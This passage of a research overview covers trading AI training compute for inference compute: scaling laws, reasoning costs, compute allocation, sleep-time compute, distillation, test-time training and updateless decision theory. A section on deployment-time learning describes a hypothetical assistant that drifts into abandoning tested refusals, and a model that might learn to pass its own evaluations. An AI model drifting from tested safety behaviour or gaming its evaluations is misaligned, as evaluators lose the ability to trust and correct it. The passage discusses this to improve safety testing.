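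The separate budgets are $6ND\le C_{\text{train}}$ for training and $2Nk\le C_{\text{inf}}$ for inference, the second counted per token of output. A model that uses both in full has

$$D=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{6N},\qquad k=\frac{C_{\text{inf}}}{2N}.$$

A larger $N$ reduces the first of the three losses but increases the other two, because it leaves less compute for data and for attempts. The usual calculation includes only the increase from having less data. Including the increase from having fewer attempts as well moves the best choice towards a smaller model trained on more tokens.

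Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights. They used eight tasks: predicting the last word of a passage, three sets of science questions, and four synthetic tests of factual recall, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning. A second version of the law, which predicts accuracy instead of loss, favoured small models even more strongly.

The researchers then compared the best small, heavily trained models with the best models under the usual "Chinchilla" approach, which considers only training compute and recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. All the models had the same training budget, $2.56\times10^{19}$ FLOP, and the same inference budget, $2\times10^9$ FLOP per token, which allows a model with $N$ weights $10^9/N$ attempts on average.

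| Task | Small model (weights) | Attempts | pass@k | Chinchilla model (weights) | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 37 million | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Arithmetic | 37 million | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Factual recall | 84 million | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| Easy science questions | 149 million | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611 million | 1.6 | 0.07% |

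The small models did better than the larger ones on all eight tasks, although both almost always failed on the easy science questions. In the first row, the 37-million-weight model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per weight, while the larger model trained on about 9 billion, or 21 per weight.

The researchers fitted both versions of the law to the 85 more conventional models and used them to predict the results of the 21 heavily trained ones. The first version was off by 2.8 percent and the second by 8.4 percent, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved. Further training on particular tasks reduced the advantage of small models but did not remove it. On one set of science questions, for example, a model with 84 million weights scored 66.8 percent, while a Chinchilla model with 347 million scored 57.6 percent.

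These results may not carry over to large models. The researchers tested only models with fewer than a billion weights, and their forecasts extend to training budgets about 400,000 times larger than any they tested.

The results also depend on pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. Suppose a small model is right 10 percent of the time and can make 27 attempts, while a larger one is right 30 percent of the time and can make two. The small model has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one right answer, and the larger one has a 51 percent chance. If nobody can tell which attempts are right and the system picks one at random, the scores are 10 and 30 percent. The law therefore suits code with reliable tests better than medical or legal advice.

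Training also changes how much each further attempt helps. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* analyses a simple linear model in which the failure rate after $k$ attempts falls roughly as $k^{-\beta_{\text{eff}}}$. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts when the exponent $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.5, but only twice as many when it is 1. The exponent is small early in training and rises to a limit set by how much the questions vary in difficulty. The paper recommends training until the exponent is close to this limit, then using compute for more attempts. The $b$ in the split above would therefore not be constant, because inference compute helps more when the model is better trained. This analysis also assumes perfect checking.

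### An estimate from released models

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to fit such a law to the largest models. Ruiloba Portilla, on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared the models' benchmark results instead. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and Ruiloba Portilla studied whether developers could get around such a limit by using more inference compute.

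On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70 percent. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The token counts give

$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300}\approx14.4,\qquad \log_{10}14.4\approx1.16,$$

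so the smaller training budget required about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. This is close to Jones's factor of 15 for Hex, though the two measurements have little in common apart from the ratio.

If a token took the same compute in both groups, $b$ would be $1/1.16$, or about 0.86, and inference should get 46 percent of the total. But a model with ten times the training compute is usually larger, so it uses more compute per token. If developers had increased model size and training data equally, it would have about 3.2 times as many weights, and the less-trained models would need only about 4.6 times as much inference compute. That would make $b$ about 1.5 and the inference share 60 percent. Both shares are consistent with Epoch AI's argument for roughly equal compute for training and inference.

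On a test of reasoning over long texts, models trained with $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP to reach the same score. This estimate comes from one score on one benchmark and uses the average of the ten best results in each group. The models in the two groups may also differ in age and training method, so compute may not explain the whole gap.

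Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which should differ less in method because they were released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On a scientific programming benchmark, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, where a developer would most want reasoning to make up for limited training.

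### Where the substitution stops

More attempts cannot help on a question the model has no chance of solving, because when $p$ is zero, pass@k is zero for any $k$. A benchmark average can hide such questions. If a model has a 20 percent chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, its average accuracy is 10 percent. It can never solve more than half the questions, however many attempts it makes, but applying the pass@k formula to the average gives more than 99 percent solved after 50 attempts.

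In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, longer reasoning also stopped raising scores beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually benefit from more of them, but their returns still diminished. In a later article on the economics of running many copies of a model, Epoch AI estimates that developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude, even when they combine several techniques.

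Extra attempts can lower the success rate if the judge that chooses among them is unreliable. Suppose an attempt is right 30 percent of the time, but one attempt in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the judge scores above every right one. With 10 attempts, the system returns a right answer about 96 percent of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it almost certainly produces hundreds of right answers, but it also has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one of the misleading answers, so its success rate falls to 37 percent.

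In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) prove a similar result for a linear model whose judge uses a slightly wrong rule. If the rule is close enough to the truth, error keeps falling as the number of samples $k$ rises. Otherwise there is a best $k$, beyond which error can increase. With a perfect judge, choosing the highest-scoring sample makes error fall in proportion to $1/k^2$. They also calculate when extra samples help more than extra training data, and find that the advantage of sampling shrinks as the task gets harder. In an experiment where one language model judged another's answers to school mathematics problems, they again observed a best number of samples.

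Outside these limits, $T\cdot I^b$ no longer describes performance. Once further reasoning stops helping, a developer has to train a better model, even if inference accounts for less than its share of total compute. Conversely, Epoch AI notes that a laboratory may exhaust every known way to save inference compute through training and still spend most of its compute on inference.

### Is the cost of reasoning permanent?

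A developer pays for training once, but for a chain of thought every time the model writes one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the scaling of AI, has argued that this makes inference a lasting economic burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument and replies to it. Ord's first claim is that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so users have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit.

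Ord's second claim is that increasing reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. If the trend continued, reinforcement learning would have to increase 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference. If $T$ in the notation above covers only reinforcement learning, $b$ would be 2, so inference should get twice as much compute as reinforcement learning.

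Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and because better algorithms can make reinforcement learning considerably more efficient. Its main objection to Ord is that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. Developers can train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better hardware and software.

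In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens was more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about five in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs \$50,000 today would cost \$500 in two years.

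*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same range for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median decline of 73 times a year for running a broad index of benchmarks, but the figure varies greatly with the chosen score and weighting. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on them and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may be unable to handle complex tasks.

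The two arguments concern different customers. Someone who needs last year's capability will soon pay much less for it, while someone who always wants the best available model has to keep paying for long reasoning. In *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, Du (2026) finds that the price per token of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while that of flagship models showed almost no steady decline, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Total spending can rise even as each task gets cheaper. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla reported in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

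Cheaper inference compute does not by itself change the best split of spending between training and inference. If a FLOP costs $q_T$ in training and $q_I$ in inference, minimising the total cost $q_TT+q_II$ gives $q_II=b\,q_TT$. When the price of an inference FLOP halves, the developer should buy twice as many inference FLOPs per training FLOP, which keeps the ratio of inference to training spending at $b$.

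### Dividing a fixed budget among queries

Once a model is in use, its operator still has to decide how much reasoning each query gets. Let $A_i(c_i)$ be the chance of answering query $i$ correctly with compute $c_i$. The operator wants the largest total $\sum_iA_i(c_i)$ for which $\sum_ic_i$ does not exceed the budget. If every query has diminishing returns, the best division has

$$A_i'(c_i)=\lambda$$

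for every query that gets some compute. The number $\lambda$ is the gain from one more unit of compute, and it has to be the same everywhere. If one query would gain more than another from the next unit, moving compute to it would improve the total.

Suppose an operator has 10 attempts to divide between two queries and can recognise right answers. Each attempt succeeds independently, with probability 0.8 on the first query and 0.1 on the second. The operator decides in advance how many attempts to give each query. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, adding one more after $k$ attempts raises the chance of solving the query by $p(1-p)^k$. For the first query, the gains are 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on. For the second, they start at 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the eighth attempt still adds 0.048, which is more than the third attempt adds on the first query.

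The best division is therefore two attempts for the first query and eight for the second, which gives success rates of 96 and 57 percent, or 1.53 right answers on average. Five attempts each would give nearly 100 and 41 percent, or 1.41 right answers. It may be best not to attempt a very hard query at all. If a third query had a success rate of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the second should get 44 attempts before the third gets any.

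An operator does not know these probabilities when the queries arrive, so Zuo and Zhu let the system learn about them as it works. In each round, the model generates a few answers to every remaining query and a verifier scores them. A query leaves the pool once one of its answers scores above a threshold, and the others share the compute it would have used. A variant gives more compute to queries whose answers differ from one another. Zuo and Zhu found that their methods could shift compute from unsolvable queries to hard but solvable ones. With the same total compute, the methods gained up to 11.1 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark and 11.2 on a programming benchmark. They depend on a reliable verifier, because a wrong answer with a high score also removes its query from the pool.

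Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, prepare the division in advance. They generated 48 answers to each of 200 questions from a mathematics benchmark and measured how accurate a majority vote would be with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers. They then treated $\lambda$ as a price for compute and gave each question the number of answers $c$ that maximised

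$$A_i(c)-\lambda c.$$

Raising the penalty per answer reduces the average number of answers, so a simple search can find the penalty that fits the budget. This works even though each additional answer doesn't always improve a vote less than the one before. For example, a second answer adds nothing, because it can only agree with the first or produce a tie.

Measuring accuracy this way takes far more compute than it saves on a single question. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to predict how many answers the model should generate, using features such as the length of the question and the model's uncertainty on one attempt. This is also amortized inference, with the classifier as the learned function that sets how much the model reasons.

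With a budget of three answers per question, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 57.5 percent accuracy when the classifier divided the answers among questions. It reached 53.4 percent with random division and 58.6 percent with the best division, calculated from the measured accuracies. Zhai and colleagues report their largest improvement, 12.8 percent, for a smaller model. That figure comes from comparing the classifier, which used an average of 2.58 answers per question, with a fixed allowance of two, where the second answer adds nothing. Compared with random division, the improvement was 7.6 percent.

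## Can reasoning be done before the question arrives, or trained into the model?

A language model often has most of its input before anyone asks a question. For example, a coding assistant can already read the repository, and a legal assistant the contract. An operator can therefore run computation on this input after training but before the question arrives.

| When the work happens | What the system has to go on | What the work produces |
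|---|---|---|
| During training | Examples of inputs it may receive | Weights that affect every later reply |
| After a document or code base arrives | That material, but no question | Notes, or temporary changes to the network |
| During a pause in a conversation or task | The exchange so far | Draft reasoning for the next turn |
| After the question arrives | The complete input | One answer |

Earlier work can serve more answers, but more of it goes to waste, because the system knows less about what it will need.

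### Studying a document before anyone asks about it

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, divide the input into a context $c$, such as a document, and a question $q$. A reasoning model normally receives both at once and spends a budget of $B$ tokens on its answer $a$. With sleep-time compute, the model works in two steps:

$$S(c)\to c',\qquad T_b(q,c')\to a.$$

In the first step, $S$, the model follows a prompt to draw inferences from the context and rewrite it in a form that could help with later questions. When a question arrives, the model reasons ($T$) over the rewritten context $c'$ with a smaller budget, $b$.

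One of their examples is a competition problem in which two players take turns removing either one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question comes later and asks how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. Before seeing it, a model can work out from the rules that the second player wins when dividing the stack size by 5 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. When the question arrives, the model only has to count the 404 sizes that leave 0 and the 405 that leave 2, which gives 809.

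Lin and colleagues built two benchmarks by splitting existing problems in this way. Stateful GSM-Symbolic has 7,500 school-level word problems, and Stateful AIME has 60 problems from a US mathematics competition. On both, models that had studied the context needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy, although OpenAI's o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on the school problems and 18 percent on the competition problems, with a similar budget for answering. For the school problems, the models prepared more by writing several independent sets of notes, and five sets generally worked better than ten.

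Ordinary reasoning did slightly better on the school problems when the budget for answering was large. Lin and colleagues suspect the notes distract the model with material irrelevant to the question.

The fivefold saving leaves out the compute spent on the notes. Suppose the notes take $s$ tokens, and a token generated while the user waits costs $t$ times as much as one generated in advance. Preparation then pays for itself after

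$$n=\frac{s}{t(B-b)}$$

questions, which is the break-even formula for learned functions applied to a single document. Lin and colleagues set $t$ at 10, because fast responses need more expensive computing arrangements. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than for a single question. Under a cap on FLOP, however, $t$ is about 1. If 20,000 tokens of notes cut the reasoning per question from 1,000 tokens to 200, they pay for themselves after 2.5 questions when $t$ is 10, but only after 25 when $t$ is 1.

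The advantage of studying in advance was also larger for more predictable questions. The researchers used another language model to estimate how probable each question was given its context, and sorted the school problems into five groups by this estimate.

The saving was smaller in a more realistic test, where a software agent had to add features that changed at least three files. The agent could explore the repository beforehand, and its score depended on whether it edited the right files. Exploring first cut the tokens needed later by a factor of up to about 1.5 when the budget was small. With a large budget, the agent did better without exploring first, perhaps because exploring tended to make it edit too many files.

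Some systems know the questions in advance. *Attention Once Is All You Need* (2026) describes "Flash Queries" for streams of data such as market prices. Users register their questions, and the system works out the answers whenever new data arrives, then returns the stored answer when someone asks. *Panini* (2026) prepares for questions nobody has registered by turning documents into a network of linked questions and answers as it stores them. On six question-answering benchmarks, it had the best average performance while giving the answering model 2 to 30 times fewer tokens than competing systems did.

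### Reasoning during a pause

A chatbot can also work while the user is typing. In *Don't Wait to Reply* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model guesses several replies the user might send and drafts its reasoning and response to each. When the real reply arrives, the system picks the closest guess and checks that draft token by token. It keeps each token with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\;\ell\cdot\frac{p(\text{token}\mid\text{real reply})}{p(\text{token}\mid\text{guessed reply})}\right),$$

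where a higher $\ell$ makes the check more lenient. At the first rejected token, the model throws away the rest of the draft and continues from there. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on three tasks with simulated users.

| Task | Accuracy, reasoning after the reply | Accuracy, reasoning ahead | Delay, reasoning after the reply | Delay, reasoning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
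| Twenty Questions | 81.1% | 82.7% | 2.15 s | 1.03 s |
| Diagnosing a patient | 46.7% | 47.4% | 2.56 s | 1.43 s |
| Clarifying a vague request | 83.0% | 83.7% | 3.04 s | 2.32 s |

The delay fell by 52 percent in Twenty Questions, where replies answer yes-or-no questions, but by only 24 percent for vague requests, where replies are hardest to guess. The method shortens the wait but doesn't save compute, because the model also reasons about replies that never come.

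Software agents have similar pauses while they wait for a program to run. *Second Thought* (2026) fills them with extra reasoning. Agents needed fewer turns on average in all nine pairings of a model with a benchmark. Their success rate rose significantly in two pairings, by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points, and did not fall significantly in any. Reasoning during the pauses also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and delay than doing at least as much extra reasoning at the usual time, before acting.

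### Training a model to answer without the reasoning

Notes about a document help only with that document. To reuse reasoning more widely, developers can distil it into the model's weights, as AlphaZero's training does with the results of search. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this with a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. Psychologists call slow, deliberate thought System 2 and fast, automatic thought System 1.

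The method needs inputs but no correct answers. The model reasons about each input several times, and the researchers keep the majority answer or discard the input if there is no majority. For some tasks they instead change something irrelevant, such as the order of two options, and keep the example only if the answer stays the same. They then delete the reasoning and train the model to produce the answer $y$ directly from the input $x$, by maximising

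$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The table shows accuracy, except for the judging task, where it shows agreement with human judges.

| Task | Direct answers before | With reasoning | Direct answers after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering despite a biased prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
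| Judging which of two answers is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The distilled judge used four tokens, compared with about 2,100 for the reasoning judge, and agreed with people more often. A distilled model can do better than the original model does with reasoning because the filter removes many of the bad answers from the training data. When Yu and colleagues skipped the filter on the last-letter task, accuracy was 87.5 percent instead of 98. Practice on the task also helped, since training on the model's filtered direct answers, produced without reasoning, raised accuracy from 30 to 69.5 percent.

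The method failed on school mathematics, scoring 7 percent. A likely reason is that each step in these problems depends on the one before, and the distilled model generated only 18 tokens on average, which left little room for sequential work. About 43 percent of the training answers were wrong, but that cannot explain such a low score.

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, hide only part of the reasoning. They make two copies of a model, a teacher that sees the question $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of a reasoning trace $z$, and a student that sees only the question. The student writes a response $y$, and training reduces

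$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,z_{\le k},y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the two copies' probabilities for the next token and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The student learns to continue as if it had already done the hidden part of the reasoning.

On school mathematics, a student model with 4 billion weights learned from a teacher that was given the whole trace. The student scored about 92 percent using roughly 290 tokens, compared with 94 percent and 2,300 tokens for full reasoning. This contrasts less with the earlier failure than it seems to, because the same model already scored 86 percent with its reasoning mode off, and 290 tokens are enough to write out a short solution.

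The other task was graph colouring, in which the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Hiding the whole trace reduced accuracy to 12 percent, below the 29 percent the student had scored before training. Students trained with 30 to 70 percent of the trace hidden beat the teacher's 92 percent by four or five points, with roughly half to two thirds of the tokens.

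Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model cannot fully internalise the reasoning for graph colouring, but one of their own comparisons complicates this. A model trained only on finished solutions, with no reasoning, coloured 88.7 percent of familiar graphs correctly in about 68 tokens. On harder graphs that needed six colours, it scored 11.4 percent, while the student with 70 percent of the trace hidden scored 79.5 percent. On school mathematics, the model trained on solutions scored zero and kept generating text until it reached the token limit. It had therefore learned to answer directly for familiar graphs, but that ability did not carry over to harder ones, much as Millidge expected of amortized optimizers.

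### Shorter answers, robots and written programs

Developers can also shorten answers by choosing suitable training data. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI (2026) used concise, correct examples to train models that answer questions about images. Its model with 4 billion weights used about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B used 1,284. Accuracy was 69.1 percent for the concise model and 70.4 percent for Qwen. Compute divided by the number of correct answers was $0.41\times10^{12}$ FLOP for the concise model and $14.58\times10^{12}$ FLOP for Qwen, about 35 times as much.

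DatologyAI, which was testing its own data-curation method, compares this to amortized inference. But each model got some questions right that the other got wrong, so the concise model had not simply compressed the other's reasoning. Longer reasoning still gave better results in one of eight groups of abilities at this size, and in four of the eight for models with 2 billion weights.

Reasoning before every movement slows a robot down. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, use reasoning only in training. A separate model generates a short explanation of each phase of a human demonstration, such as why the hand has to grip a bottle before turning it. As the robot's network learns to predict movements, an extra term in the training objective pulls its internal representation of each movement towards a numerical summary of the matching explanation. Li, Li and colleagues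 remove the parts added for this after training, so the finished policy runs exactly as fast as it would without them.

In simulation, this policy adjusted a bottle successfully in 90 percent of trials. A policy trained on the same demonstrations without explanations succeeded in 79 percent, and one that received the explanations as input succeeded in 71 percent. Success also rose on two tasks that were not in the demonstrations, from 45 to 54 percent and from 20 to 26 percent. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

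A language model can also turn its reasoning into an ordinary computer program. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), a language model tries out control programs in a simulator, studies the results and revises the code. The final program runs without the model. This resembles Chapman's Blockhead, except that a language model, not a human programmer, writes the code.

On 27 control tasks, the best programs, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.656. Writing the programs took 23 hours, compared with 5.1 hours to train the PPO networks, but running all the tests then took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the advantage came from tasks with a limited set of actions, where the programs averaged 0.864 and PPO 0.733. On tasks with continuous movements, the programs averaged 0.633 and PPO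 0.603.

### Adjusting the network to the text it has received

Training can also happen after the input arrives. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's (Not) Just Put Things in Context*, use it to help models find information in long texts. In attention, the network computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The resulting scores determine how much each earlier token contributes. If $m$ irrelevant tokens score within $\Delta$ of the relevant one, the relevant token's share of attention is at most

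$$\frac{1}{1+me^{-\Delta}}.$$

With $\Delta=5$, that limit is about 60 percent for 100 irrelevant tokens but only 1.5 percent for 10,000. A longer chain of thought may not help, because the model generates every new token with the same weights and can miss the same information again. When Bansal and colleagues hid a one-line bug in code, extra reasoning helped less as the amount of code grew.

Their remedy is to adjust the weights that produce the queries. The model reads the text once and stores its keys and values, which carry the information that attention retrieves. It then takes $N$ small training steps. In each one it practises predicting the next token in a random stretch of $k$ tokens from the text, and only the query weights change. Changing all the weights would mean processing the whole text again at every step. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one such step takes as much compute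 as generating about 120,000 tokens. The query-only method takes as much compute as generating about

$$2Nk$$

tokens of reasoning. With 32 steps on stretches of 128 tokens, that is 8,192 tokens, the amount that Bansal and colleagues gave the models that reasoned in words.

With equal FLOP, the weight updates scored higher on average than reasoning did on two collections of long-text tasks. They raised the average score of a 4-billion-weight model by 12.6 points on one collection and 14.1 on the other. The gains were largest when the model had to find and combine scattered information. The gains on summaries were small and similar to those from reasoning. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the result may differ for stronger reasoning models.

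The goal of these updates is to predict the text, not to answer a particular question, so an operator could presumably make them before a question arrives and reuse them for several, as with sleep-time notes.

Other researchers keep the weights fixed and rework what the network has stored about the text. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a model that makes several extra passes over a stretch of text before removing it from attention. The passes store information in "fast weights", numbers the network rewrites as it reads. More passes helped the model reason about the removed text.

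*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to ordinary transformers. The adapted models keep the text and use the extra passes to refine its keys and values. On unfamiliar code, a model that made two passes in total predicted as well as an ordinary model given 2.10 times as much preceding text. With four passes, the factor was 2.39. The models must be trained with this mechanism, which multiplies training compute by roughly the number of passes. They also predicted worse than the ordinary model at the start of a text, before the first extra pass, which suggests that they rely more on context and less on stored knowledge.

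### When a deployed model keeps learning

An operator can delete notes and undo temporary weight changes when they are no longer needed. If a deployed system keeps its weight changes, training continues during use, and one user's conversation can affect later replies to everyone else.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why learning during deployment matters for safety testing. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before testing and releasing it, so people use the same model that was tested. If a system keeps learning after release, its weights gradually move away from the ones evaluators tested. According to the post, the most advanced models were not yet learning this way at scale in January 2026.

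The post distinguishes updating a model's weights from memory features, which store text and add it to later inputs. With fixed weights, the policy stays the same and only its input changes, so deleting a harmful document removes its influence. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But evaluators who test a fixed-weight model without its stored notes could miss behaviour that the notes cause.

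The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Some users object when it refuses to help with a security task, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If 99 out of 100 do, giving in satisfies nearly everyone, and the assistant learns to give in to the hundredth too. The results of the original test of its refusals then no longer describe its behaviour, even though nobody has attacked it. Training for new skills can also overwrite safety training, since both use the same weights.

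DatologyAI proposes a slower loop that avoids part of this problem. Developers would look for recurring questions on which the current model spends many tokens and add concise examples of them to the next model's training data. The way people use one version would still influence the weights of the next, but each version would stay fixed after release, so evaluators could test it beforehand.

For systems that learn continuously, the Oxford post suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it must be tested again, logging what it learns, and keeping the parts that implement safe behaviour separate from the parts that change. A model that is tested constantly might learn from the tests how to pass them. Evaluators could instead check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are intact after each batch of updates, but current methods for finding such mechanisms assume that the network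 does not change.

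## When does the best policy differ from the best action for the input received?

The trade-offs so far concern how much computation it takes to find a good response and how much accuracy a shortcut loses. They assume that the best response is the same whether the agent chooses it in advance or after receiving the input. For an agent with unlimited computation, this is usually true, and a short proof shows when.

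Let $s$ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know, such as whether a user is malicious, and let $U(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when $s$ is the case. Before any input arrives, the agent gives probability $P(s,x)$ to the combination of $s$ with input $x$. Since $P(s,x)=P(x)P(s\mid x)$, the expected value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_s P(s,x)\,U(s,\pi(x))=\sum_x P(x)\Big[\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,U(s,\pi(x))\Big].$$

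The expression in brackets is the expected value of the action $\pi(x)$ under the agent's beliefs after seeing $x$. As with the assistant's 1,000 messages, each entry of the policy affects only its own bracket. Because $P(x)$ is never negative, the agent can therefore get the highest possible total by maximising each bracket separately. So the best policy takes the best updated action on every input with positive probability. It can take any action on inputs with probability zero, and choose freely between equally good actions, without changing the total.

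Suppose that answering message 17 is worth 1 if the user is honest and −2 if the user is malicious, while refusing is worth 0. Before the message arrives, the probability is 0.001 that a malicious user sends it and 0.00099 that an honest one does, so answering adds $0.00099-0.002=-0.00101$ to the value of the policy. Once the message has arrived, answering is worth about −0.51, which is the same figure divided by 0.00199, the probability of the message, so refusing is better by both calculations.

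The same sum supports conditionalization, the ordinary rule for revising beliefs, which replaces $P(s)$ with $P(s\mid x)$. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) describes a result from Brown (1976) that an agent makes the best decisions in expectation, judged by its prior beliefs, if it revises those beliefs by conditionalizing. Any other revision either leaves the agent's actions unchanged or makes some of them worse by the same standard. In such problems, an agent that trusts its prior beliefs should therefore be willing to update them.

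The proof assumes that the payoff on an input depends only on the situation and the action taken there, and that the policy doesn't change the probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the calculation without those assumptions. If $\phi$ is the statement that the agent takes a certain action on a certain input, then

$$E(u\mid\phi)=\sum_o p(o\mid\phi)\,E(u\mid\phi,o),$$

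where $o$ ranges over everything the agent might observe. The action can matter elsewhere by changing the utility expected after other observations, or by changing how likely the observations are. If it has no real effect of either kind, an updateless agent acts exactly as an updateful one would.

Because the operator gives a bonus for treating messages 17 and 18 differently, the response to one message affects the payoff for the other. A policy can also affect which inputs arise. In poker, for example, an opponent who expects a certain response can avoid the situation that calls for it.

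Actions also affect later inputs in ordinary situations such as chess, but this alone doesn't make the best policy differ from the best action. By the time the later input arrives, the agent knows what it did earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, note that the timing of decisions hardly matters in the standard model if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. In that model, chance events can depend on the agent's past actions but not on its plans. The best policy and the best action differ only in unusual cases, such as when a predictor responds to what the agent would have done, or when the agent cannot tell two occasions apart.

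### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a being called Omega that is perfectly honest and can predict an agent's decisions. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for \$100. On heads, it gives the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has come up tails.

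| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +\$10,000 | −\$100 | +\$4,950 | −\$100 |
| Refuse | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |

The payoff on heads depends on the policy's entry for tails, so the sum no longer splits into separate brackets. An updateful agent that has seen tails assigns heads zero probability and compares losing \$100 with losing nothing. An updateless agent still counts the \$10,000, because the policy of paying would have earned it on heads.

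The earlier calculation leaves plenty of room for error. Paying is the better policy whenever the probability of heads is more than $100/10{,}100$, or about 1 percent. The predictor can also be poor. If it is right with probability $r$ about either policy, paying is better when

$$-50+5{,}000\,r>5{,}000\,(1-r),$$

which requires only that $r$ exceed 0.505.

An agent that knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit \$1,000 if it refused to pay. After tails, it would lose \$100 by paying and \$1,000 by refusing, so even an updateful agent would pay. In Nesov's thought experiment, the agent learns about the game too late to sign such a contract. He also specifies that the agent will never meet Omega again, and that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel worlds, if there are any. Paying therefore brings the agent no later benefit, and practically no other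 version of it collects the \$10,000.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. If the game repeats, causal decision theory seems to recommend paying too, because paying now raises the chance of getting \$10,000 in the next round.

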